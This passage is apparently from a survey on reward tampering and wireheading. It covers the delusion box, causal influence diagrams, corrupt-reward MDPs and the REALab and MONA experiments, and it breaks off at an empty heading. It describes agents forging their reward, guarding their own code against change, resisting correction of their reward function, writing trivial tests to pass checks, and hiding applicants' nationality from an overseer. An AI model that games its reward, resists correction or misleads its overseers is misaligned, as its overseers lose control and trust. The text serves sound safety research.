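Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the fraction positive, so stronger selection always helps. With $a = 4$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$, the goal rises by 0.8 for each unit of measured score. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, the goal falls by 0.25 per unit. This resembles the careless arm, whose undetected damage is greatest when its work is worst. Stronger selection can therefore lower the true reward even with light tails, if the errors are large and grow as the true reward falls.

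Dependence between the goal and the error can also reverse the usual effect of the error's tails. When the two are independent, thicker tails do more harm. But Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors tend to occur when the goal is small, and in that case the goal falls towards zero faster when the error's tail is thinner. They chose this form of dependence to make the calculation possible, so the result shows only that the tails alone are not a reliable guide to the harm.

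### Pessimism and inverse reward design

Another way to limit the selection effect is to lower the scores of unfamiliar options. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this when choosing the best of $N$ candidates. It trains one model to imitate another on familiar examples, then penalises candidates for which the imitation is poor. In a simplified setting, the paper proves that pessimistic selection beats ordinary selection by an amount that grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N}$. The proof assumes normally distributed candidates and a learned reward that scores the relevant features correctly but also responds to irrelevant ones. If an unfamiliar feature were valuable, the penalty would still count against it, just as MOReL's penalty counted against the better way of sorting.

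Inverse reward design instead treats the implemented reward as evidence about what the designers want. Laidlaw and colleagues include it among proposals that infer the true reward from the implemented one and the environment its designers had in mind. Suppose the robot initially thinks it equally likely that the engineers care only about the number of parcels or only about undamaged ones. If they wrote the reward while testing with unbreakable parcels, they would have written the same plain count in either case, so the probabilities stay equal. Suppose instead that they tested with fragile parcels, and that engineers would write a plain count 10 per cent of the time if they cared about damage and 90 per cent if they did not. The plain count then lowers the probability that they care about damage from 50 to 10 per cent.

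After the tests with unbreakable parcels, the robot is uncertain whether the engineers care about damage, and it needs a rule for acting on that uncertainty. At two parcels per step it would earn 2 if they don't care and 0.8 if they do, an average of 1.4. Careful sorting earns 1 in both cases, so a robot that maximises the average will still throw the parcels. A robot that maximises the worse of the two outcomes will work at 1.5 parcels per step, the best speed in the table for engineers who care about damage. If they don't care, they get a quarter less reward than they could have had.

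The method depends on the robot considering the right hypothesis and having a reasonable model of how engineers write rewards. The robot must also be able to predict damage that its camera cannot see. If it cannot represent "undamaged" as a feature, it will mistake a plain count for the whole task.

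## When the agent can change its own reward signal

An agent that can tamper with its reward can get high reward without doing its task, even if the reward function is accurate. The parcel robot might overwrite the memory cell that stores its count, or feed the counter a false picture. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies an idealised version of this ability, called the delusion box.

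### The delusion box

The delusion box sits between the environment and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent outputs an ordinary action and a short program $d$. The environment produces an observation $o^e$, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives $o = d(o^e)$. The initial program leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that always outputs the highest reward.

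Ring and Orseau's agents have unlimited computation, and their rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $P$ be the probability an agent assigns to the box's existence, and let $r$ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, because it pays 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't. Not using it is worth at most $Pr + (1-P)$, since the agent could earn no more than 1 in a world without the box. A reward maximiser therefore prefers the box at the latest when

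$$P > Pr + (1 - P), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

For $r = 0.75$ the threshold is 0.8.

These are worst-case bounds, so an agent may turn to the box much sooner. Suppose it plans 100 steps ahead and can try the box for one step to see whether it works. If there is no box, the agent loses at most 1 point. If there is one, it gains 0.25 at each of the 100 steps, or 25 points. The trial is worthwhile when $25P > 1 - P$, which holds once the probability $P$ that there is a box exceeds about 0.04. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as sure of the box as it needs to be.

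They compare four kinds of agent, which differ only in what they maximise and how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in its observations | Sets the reward to 1 and can leave its other observations alone |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal early, as judged from its observations | Feeds itself the shortest sequence that counts as success |
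| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | The share of possible worlds that its observations rule out | Does not use it consistently |

For the goal-seeking agent, each step of delay halves the value of success. If three forged observations are enough and the real task takes six steps, the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-6}$, or one eighth.

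The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it learns nothing about the world behind the box from the output of a program it wrote. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. However, a source of surprises that the agent did not write can distract it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave curiosity-driven agents a "noisy TV" and an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned the task. A pure knowledge-seeker would also have no particular reason to do an assigned task such as sorting parcels.

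In a second version of the model, the environment can read and overwrite the agent's program. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets its reward to 0. An intact agent can get a reward of 1 from the box at every step, so its best policy is to protect its program, and it behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. A parcel robot in this position would stop sorting and guard its power cable. It could still watch for danger, because it needs to forge only the reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because their forgeries replace the observations that would warn them of danger.

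Researchers often use the term wireheading for an agent changing its own reward signal, after a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their brains. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that the delusion box is precisely analogous to wireheading only for reinforcement-learning agents, because other agents have no reward signal.

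### The general argument

The same reasoning applies without a delusion box if four premises hold:

1. A physical process produces the reward.
2. Some actions available to the agent change that process.
3. The agent learns that they do, and how much reward would follow.
4. The agent chooses the actions with the highest expected observed reward.

The agent will then tamper whenever tampering brings more observed reward than anything else it can do. But it gains nothing by tampering with a reward function that already gives every state the maximum reward, for example, and it may lose reward if engineers notice the tampering and switch the agent off.

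Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) defend a version of this argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. In their main example, a "magic box" displays a number that measures how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well, that its reward is the number on the box or that it is the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by putting paper showing a different number in front of the camera. According to The Decoder, the agent will then remember a reward that matched the paper and not the box, so it will maximise the number the camera reads.

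This result follows from four of the paper's assumptions: a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does, rationally weighs what it would gain and lose by learning, has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis, and would lose little by running the experiment under either hypothesis. Two more assumptions concern people's chances of stopping the agent. An agent with a rich set of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, and an advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent in any contest it is possible to win. From all six, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that the consequences would be catastrophic.

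Whether the assumptions about bias and the reward lost to experiments hold depends heavily on the agent's circumstances. For an agent that has only seen chessboards, "winning earns reward" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a memory cell in a computer it has never observed. Experiments also risk a larger share of the agent's total reward when its planning horizon is short. If the agent in the delusion-box example planned two steps ahead instead of 100, a one-step trial would be worthwhile only if $P$ exceeded two thirds.

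### Isolation and exploration

Engineers can try to make the second premise false by isolating the reward process, for example by mounting the camera out of the arm's reach and running the counter on a separate computer. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that preventing wireheading requires designs in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation will keep working as agents become more capable. They mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A program that can only press the game's buttons could in principle use the bug to set its own score.

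The third premise fails if the agent never discovers how much reward it would get by tampering. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, points out that theorems guaranteeing convergence to the optimal policy rely on conditions that don't hold in the real world. An agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so real agents won't explore that thoroughly. Turner expects that they won't explore wireheading either.

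Random exploration is unlikely to find a long sequence of actions. Suppose tilting the camera takes ten particular actions in a row, and the parcel robot picks one of its four actions at random on a tenth of its steps. If its usual policy never takes any of the ten, the chance that it completes the sequence from a given step is $0.025^{10}$, or about one in ten million billion. If a single bump were enough to tilt the camera, the chance would be 1 in 40 at each step.

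An agent that plans with a model of the world may not need to discover the exploit by accident. It could infer from ordinary experience that the count depends on the picture and that a push would move the camera. Everitt and colleagues note that people can see how such exploits would raise reward, so an advanced learning system could in principle see this too. The objection from exploration is therefore strong for a simple learner that would have to stumble through a long sequence of actions, but much weaker for an agent that can predict the results of actions it has never tried.

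### Whether trained agents aim at reward

Turner also rejects the fourth premise for agents trained with model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without learning a model of the environment. In the simplest of these, REINFORCE, the update for an action $a$ taken in state $s$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\alpha$ for the step size and $G$ for the return that followed. The return determines how much more likely the action becomes. But the policy need not contain any representation of reward, and an action that the agent never takes produces no update.

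Turner describes an AI that a person rewards for putting trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever computations led to that behaviour, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. Suppose the AI later learns that a button delivers the reward. It can predict that pressing the button would train it to press the button more and to put away less trash. If its goal is to tidy up, it has a reason not to press the button.

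Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as the trash ending up in the can. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet it did not produce animals that pursue genetic fitness as their goal.

This objection has limits. Turner accepts that AIXI would maximise reward, and expects generally intelligent agents to value reward to some degree, though not as their main goal. A program that uses a model to search ahead and picks the plan with the highest predicted reward satisfies the fourth premise by design. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's counterargument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

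Training on many different tasks might also produce a general habit of seeking reward, as Turner acknowledges. Suppose a policy plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with only 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must work out from the rewards what counts as success in each game and then pursue it. The same strategy could lead it to the camera. Researchers have begun to test whether trained language models seek reward in this way.

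An agent might also interfere with its reward to protect its current values. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of the reward button to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. The engineers would lose control of the reward in either case, but removing the incentive to collect reward would not remove this second motive.

### Agents that value a modelled world

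Designers can also build an agent that does not choose by observed reward. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed an agent that first finds the model $\lambda(h)$ that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations, and then scores what the model implies about the hidden state of the world:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q), \qquad u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, \lambda(h))\; u(h, z).$$

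Here $\rho(q)$ is the prior probability of model $q$, and $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states. Hibbard gives the example of believing that one's dogs are resting happily in the kitchen while they are out of sight. Someone who cares about the dogs wants to know how they actually are, so a pleasant illusion is of no use.

Suppose the parcel arm can either throw a parcel, which lands in the bin with probability 0.8, or hold a picture of a newly arrived parcel in front of the camera. A reward maximiser expects a reward of 0.8 from throwing and 1 from holding up the picture. Hibbard's agent takes its own actions into account when it models the environment, so the bin in its model is still empty after it holds up the picture. It therefore values throwing at 0.8 and holding up the picture at 0.

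Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples but no general proof. The designers also have to describe parcels and bins before they know how the agent's learned model will represent them. If nothing in the model matches the description, the agent fails or has to keep searching. A description loose enough to match a picture of a parcel would bring back the original problem.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, so that designers don't have to write the function by hand. This alone does not prevent wireheading, because an agent that believes every reward will conclude from a forged reward of 1 that the state is worth 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

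One proposal allows an action only if two forecasts agree: the reward the agent expects to observe, and the reward it would expect if an honest judge applied the true utility function. Consider a chess program that receives a reward of $-1$, 0 or 1 and has no idea which positions win. It expects an honest judge to give each reward with a probability of one third. If it rigs its sensor to report 1, it is certain to observe 1. The forecasts disagree, so the agent may not rig the sensor, and the designers don't have to forbid rigging explicitly. Under this constraint, the value of an action depends only on the states it leads to and the agent's beliefs about their utility. It is still unclear how to construct forecasts that reliably agree for honest actions.

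### Corrupt rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked what an agent can learn when it doesn't know which rewards are false. Their corrupt-reward MDP adds a corruption function $C_s$ to an ordinary MDP:

$$r^{\text{observed}}(s) = C_s\big(r^{\text{true}}(s)\big).$$

In a normal state, the corruption function $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so the corruption function for the shower turns every true reward into an observed reward of 1.

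"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest regret that any policy can have. The proof pairs each world with another in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and the corruption function changes so that the agent observes the same rewards in both.

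Suppose the house robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 for baking cakes. In one possible world, the true reward is 0.8 for baking and 0 for showering. In another, it is 0.2 for baking and 1 for showering. A robot that always showers loses 0.8 per step in the first world, and one that always bakes loses 0.8 per step in the second. A robot that divides its time equally loses 0.4 per step in either world, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. A more intelligent robot would do no better, because it would always observe the same data in both worlds.

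The theorem makes very weak assumptions, but adding stronger ones does not always solve the problem. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues show that a reward maximiser and a Bayesian agent that tries to maximise true reward can both still fail on some problems where only a few states can be corrupt, most states have a high true reward, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. With ten states, each agent can lose an average of 0.9 per step, out of a possible 1. The Bayesian agent fails because it comes to treat a particular observed reward as the best sign of a high true reward, and a corrupt state may produce exactly that observed reward.

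In these problems, the agent learns about a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no way to check whether the reward it observes there is corrupt. Decoupled feedback can provide a check by giving the agent information about one state while it is in another. Another proposed remedy is quantilisation, which means choosing at random among options with a high observed reward. If 100 states show a reward of at least 0.8 and at most five states are corrupt, a random choice among the 100 has an expected true reward of at least $0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.76$, whereas an agent that maximises observed reward might choose a corrupt state every time.

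### Causal diagrams

A corrupt-reward MDP does not distinguish a boat that circles for points from a robot that short-circuits its sensor. In both cases, some states have a false reward. Everitt and colleagues, in their later work on tampering, use causal influence diagrams to show how an action reaches the reward. These diagrams represent decisions, rewards and other variables as nodes, and arrows between them show what can affect what. For the parcel robot, the important paths are

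$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{sorting a parcel:} \quad & A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2, \\
\text{rewriting the counter:} \quad & A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2, \\
\text{moving the camera:} \quad & A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2.
\end{aligned}
$$

As before, $\Theta$ is the reward program and $\Theta^O$ is the camera's setting. An agent can have a reward-based incentive to influence a variable only if that variable lies on a path from an action to a reward. We can use a diagram to prove that such an incentive is absent, but not that it is present, because an arrow shows only that one variable may affect another.

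Designers can remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward signal by changing what the agent maximises. A robot may still be physically able to rewrite its reward counter, but it no longer gains from doing so.

### Optimising the current reward function

To remove the incentive to rewrite the counter, the agent can use its present reward function to judge every future it considers. At time $k$, it maximises

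$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t).$$

Suppose the parcel robot could rewrite the counter to give 100 points per step for doing nothing. An ordinary reward maximiser would make the change. An agent that optimises its current reward function would evaluate the plan with the present counter and score it 0, because there would be no parcels in the bin.

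The plan also depends on what the agent expects to do after its reward function changes. An agent that anticipates such changes has an incentive to prevent them, because its future self would otherwise pursue something else. An agent can instead plan as if it will keep following its current reward function, even if that function will change. It then has no reason to cause changes or to prevent them.

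Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid that contains rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives reward for rocks. This mistake is corrected when the agent passes a user on its path. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each type of object between $-1$ and $+1$.

| Agent | What happens to the reward function | What the agent collects |
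|---|---|---|
| Maximises observed reward | It sets both rewards to $+1$ | Rocks and diamonds |
| Optimises the current function and anticipates changes | It avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Optimises the current function and ignores future changes | It passes the user, who corrects the function | Diamonds |

The second agent protects its reward function from both accidents and repairs, so engineers who expect to correct mistakes would prefer the third. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally behave like the third agent, while some versions of SARSA may behave like the second. SARSA is a related method that learns the value of the actions the agent will actually take. Ignoring future changes has a drawback, as Miles's experiment showed when a Q-learning agent drank the whisky that made it move at random.

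These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption can fail if other people can inspect the function, because the agent may then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. For an agent that anticipates changes, the results also assume that the function reveals nothing about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent may alter it to learn from the user's reaction. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies optimisation of the current reward function to practical deep reinforcement learning.

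Even when the assumptions hold, this design does not stop the agent from falsifying the function's inputs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical agent that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that its current objective favours the change, so it avoids rewriting its goal. Ring and Orseau note that it would still use the delusion box. The agent has no need to change its original reward function, because a forged observation scores well under it.

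### Rewards based on beliefs

Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's proposal as a remedy for false inputs. The reward function receives the agent's belief state $B_t$ instead of the camera picture $O_t$. The belief state summarizes everything the agent has inferred from its past actions and observations. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond to its lens still believes there is no diamond, so it gains no reward from doing so.

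However, the agent's way of representing beliefs may change. Suppose one version of its model represents 90 per cent confidence that the bin is full as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and a later version represents the same confidence as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A fixed reward function would then favour the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipates this may try to prevent updates to its model. An agent that plans as if its model will stay the same has no incentive to do so, provided that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

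The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may enter a belief state that the function misinterprets. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is done. If no sensor can detect a crushed parcel, the agent's beliefs will not reliably distinguish crushed parcels from intact ones.

Another option is to base the reward on the full history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, a reward function that gives reward only for following that policy leaves the agent no incentive to falsify its inputs. But engineers who could write such a function could usually program the policy directly.

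An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has some reason to keep the picture accurate, because it needs the information. But if the parcel robot uses a different camera to guide its arm, it can cover the camera over the bin without losing any information it needs.

### Gaming or tampering

To draw the diagrams, the designers must decide which parts of the world belong to the reward process. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, they treat the tiles as settings of the reward function, so stepping on them counts as tampering. In a game whose rules allowed players to change the value of each object, the same moves would be good play.

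The Super Mario bug is ambiguous for the same reason. A program that uses the bug to overwrite the memory cell holding the score is tampering if that cell is part of the reward process. If the cell is just another part of the game, the program is gaming the reward by scoring in an unintended way.

A self-driving car might find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived. If the receiver always misreports one street as the destination, the car can drive there without changing how the receiver works. This is gaming, because the receiver was wrong about that street from the start. If the car instead interferes with the receiver so that it starts reporting the wrong place, the car is tampering with the input.

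People can be part of the reward process too. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes". An algorithm that does this is gaming a poor measure of useful content if the reward process is only the program that counts likes, but it is tampering with the reward process if that process includes users' judgement. A designer who draws the narrower boundary, around the program alone, might replace likes with a better measure, such as a survey. But an algorithm that can influence what users like may also influence how they answer a survey, so it is safer here to draw the wider boundary, which includes users' judgement.

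## Learning from feedback that the agent can influence

Engineers can also leave the learning algorithm mostly as it is and change the feedback it learns from, so that successful tampering is no longer reinforced. They can test this in REALab, a simulator DeepMind built in 2020, where the reward reaches the learner only through parts of the simulated world that the agent can influence.

### A reward made of two blocks

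REALab is a 3D world in which the agent moves around and picks up objects. Kumar and colleagues store the reward as the distance between two blocks. The simulator writes a reward by placing the second block at the right distance from the first block's original position. The learner reads the reward by measuring the current distance between the blocks. The blocks obey the same physics as everything else, so the agent can push, carry or throw them.

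Suppose the first block stands at 0 and the simulator writes a reward of 3 by placing the second block at 3. If the agent pushes the second block to 8, the learner reads 8, but only that reward is wrong, because the simulator repositions the second block when it writes the next one. If the agent instead pushes the first block to −5, the learner also reads 8, and every later reward will be 5 too high.

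The matching formal model is the corrupt-feedback MDP, which extends the corrupt-reward MDP to other kinds of feedback. It contains an ordinary MDP whose reward $r$ is the true reward, which is only for evaluation and never reaches the learner. The agent's designers separately choose a feedback function $\delta$ for training. At each step the agent takes an action $A_t$ and may send a query $K_t$, and then

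$$D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t), \qquad \tilde D_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}).$$

Here $D$ is the true feedback, $\tilde D$ is what the learner observes, and $c$ is the corruption function. The agent's action can affect the corruption by affecting the next state $S_{t+1}$.

For the parcel robot, the feedback could be the true reward, a demonstration of the next movement, or a supervisor's opinion of a movement the robot proposes. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the query is the action just taken and the feedback is its reward. Kumar and colleagues assume that the feedback is accurate until something corrupts it, so their model covers tampering but not gaming.

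### Acting on one sample and asking about another

In approval feedback, a supervisor scores an action, taking its long-term consequences into account. The agent therefore only has to maximise its next score, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.

Approval alone does not remove the incentive to tamper. Suppose a supervisor types approvals into a display that the parcel robot can knock with its arm. Sorting deserves an approval of 1 and knocking the display deserves 0, but a knock adds 10 to the number shown. If the robot asks for approval of an action after taking it, it observes 1 for sorting and 10 for knocking, so it learns to knock.

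*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes sampling two actions independently from the policy at each step. The agent carries out the first, $a$, and asks for approval of the second, $k$. It then applies the REINFORCE update to $k$ only, with the observed approval in place of the return.

Suppose the robot currently sorts half the time and knocks half the time. Knocking then adds 10 to half of all approvals, whichever action the robot asked about. Approval averages $1 + 5 = 6$ for queries about sorting and $0 + 5 = 5$ for queries about knocking. Sorting still averages 1 more than knocking, so the robot learns to sort.

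The same holds for any policy if the corruption adds an amount $c_{s'}$ that depends on the new state $s'$ but not on the query. The expected update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

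The corruption splits off as a separate factor because it depends on $a$, and $a$ and $k$ are independent. The factor beside it is zero, because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

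Only the true approval remains. If the agent instead asks about the action it took, then $k = a$, so the corruption varies with the query and the split fails. Decoupling removes the corruption only on average. Individual updates still contain it, so large corruptions make learning noisier.

Q-learning needs a further correction because the policy changes during training. Suppose the robot knocks 90 per cent of the time in one phase of training and 10 per cent in another of equal length. The average corruption is 9 in the first phase and 1 in the second. The robot asks about knocking mostly in the first phase, so feedback on knocking averages $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 1 = 8.2$, while feedback on sorting averages only 2.8. Knocking looks better, even though no knock depended on a query. Uesato and colleagues correct this by making each update larger when the policy was less likely to ask that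 query. Both phases then count equally for both actions, and the averages return to 5 for knocking and 6 for sorting.

They simulated a two-action problem with the same approvals and the same corruption of 10. With the correction, the learned values favoured the better action more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 per cent of runs. This happened in 15 per cent of runs without the correction, and in none without decoupling.

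### The Unlock Door experiment

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a REALab task called Unlock Door. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor opens the door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first.

Each agent trained for about 100 million steps, except the one that learned from ordinary rewards, which trained for three times as long. The researchers used two random seeds for most agents and tested the trained policies over 5,000 episodes. They counted an episode as tampering if the number read from the blocks ever differed by more than 10 from the number written. The approvals came from a neural network that had already learned the task from a secure reward, one the agent could not influence. This network did not penalise tampering.

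| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |

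The agent trained on ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. The approval agents without decoupling gathered apples, but grabbed a block when their route took them close to one. The agent with the secure reward gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its tampering rate of 6 per cent is roughly the rate of accidents. The agent trained with decoupled approval and a policy gradient tampered no more often than that. A penalty from a learned tampering detector did not help.

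Approval alone accounted for most of the improvement, reducing tampering from 78 to 18 per cent, but that comparison changes two things at once, because the agent stops planning ahead and its feedback comes from a network that already knows the task. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 18 to 6 per cent. This effect is probably real, since tampering rates for the approval agents varied by less than 3 percentage points between seeds, but only two seeds were run. The rise in return from 13.4 to 13.7 is too small to count as evidence of an improvement, because returns varied by up to 1 between seeds.

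A broader test used 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and four actions. Decoupled approval earned more than 80 per cent of the approver's return in every problem, while approval without decoupling did so in 35 per cent of them. These problems are far simpler than a 3D world, but the results make it unlikely that the method works only for one arrangement of apples and blocks.

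### Assumptions behind decoupled approval

The proof requires the corruption to raise or lower all approvals equally. If a knock made the display show 10 whatever the supervisor typed, a robot that always knocked would learn nothing from the approvals. Uesato and colleagues also mention "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the approval only for queries about themselves.

Suppose that knocking adds 10 to the feedback on queries about knocking and nothing to the feedback on queries about sorting. If the robot knocks with probability $p$, queries about knocking receive $10p$ on average, while queries about sorting still receive 1. Training then favours knocking if $p$ is above 0.1 and discourages it if $p$ is below 0.1, so the robot is safe only if it rarely knocks at the start. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a similar effect lets decoupled approval work in REALab, where the assumption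 in their proof does not strictly hold.

The approver is a bigger obstacle to using the method. In Unlock Door, the approver had already solved the task with a secure reward, and engineers who had such a reward would not need decoupled approval. A human approver would have to judge actions the agent never takes by imagining their results. People also could not score 100 million actions, though Uesato and colleagues cite earlier approval methods that learned to play an Atari bowling game from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

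Decoupling protects the approver's judgement from corruption but does not make that judgement better. In a second task, Seek-Avoid, approvers that had learned without a penalty for tampering often tampered, and so did the agents trained on their approval. When the researchers trained the approver to avoid tampering, the agents trained on its approval tampered in only 1 to 3 per cent of episodes, with or without decoupling.

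Short-sightedness helps only if tampering takes several steps. In Unlock Door, an action is a small movement, so a short-sighted agent far from the blocks gains nothing by walking towards them. If an action is instead an instruction such as "reorganise the workspace", which sets off a long series of movements, one action can include the whole act of tampering. Decoupling matters most in such cases, because stopping the agent from planning ahead does not prevent the tampering.

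REALab is also a small world in which tampering has little to do with the task. The agents could gather apples without touching the blocks, and when the blocks were too far away, they never discovered the benefit of moving them, so Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance to make tampering likely enough to study. By contrast, an assistant that learns from its user's ratings has to influence the user to do its job. The agents in REALab also could not alter their own code. Kumar and colleagues therefore consider a method's failure in REALab decisive, but not its success.

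### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A later method keeps approval and short-sightedness but drops the second sample. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The agent learns to choose

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\big],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

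Tilting the parcel robot's camera gives a reward of 5 per step instead of 1, but only after ten steps of unrewarded movement. With $\gamma = 0.9$, tilting yields more discounted reward than careful sorting only if the robot optimizes over at least 16 steps. A robot trained with MONA optimizes over one step, so it learns to tilt the camera only if the overseer prefers each of the ten movements to sorting. An overseer who does not understand the plan would have no reason to prefer them.

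Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it does have an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by misleading the overseer. Decoupled approval was designed to address some of the ways an agent can corrupt this immediate feedback, so the two methods address partly different problems.

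### Tests of MONA

Camera Dropbox, one of three test environments, is a small grid with boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box pushed into the hole earns 1 point, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. The approval came from the value function of a policy that never does this. Blocking the camera would not help that policy, so blocking earned no approval.

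The agent pushed in a single box when its horizon was one step, but began to block the camera at longer horizons. Random errors in the approval made very short-sighted agents incompetent, but a somewhat longer horizon compensated for them. Horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still produced the intended behaviour, according to *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), an interview with one of the method's developers. Lindner considers random errors fairly harmless, because they are unlikely to favour every step of a long plan, and worries more about systematic ones.

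Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on this task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from their released data that ordinary training ended with the unintended strategy in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended one in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent.

The other two environments used a language model and had two steps each. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which earned reward for passing those tests. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on held-out tests. The model trained with MONA earned less observed reward but did better on the held-out tests, across ten random seeds for each method.

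In the other, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that cash flow gave the right answer 70 per cent of the time and nationality gave it every time. With ordinary training, the model scored above 70 per cent by hiding nationality in the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. With MONA, the model scored about 70 per cent, and changing only the nationality on an application did not affect its performance.

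The result depended on where the approval came from. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a design they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval, in which a frozen copy of the model finished each loan decision and the resulting score served as approval. The summaries again conveyed nationality. Freezing the copy stopped the model from coordinating with its own future versions, but the model could still write summaries that swayed the copy. Basing approval on outcomes therefore restored the incentive that the short horizon had removed.

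### Choosing the overseer

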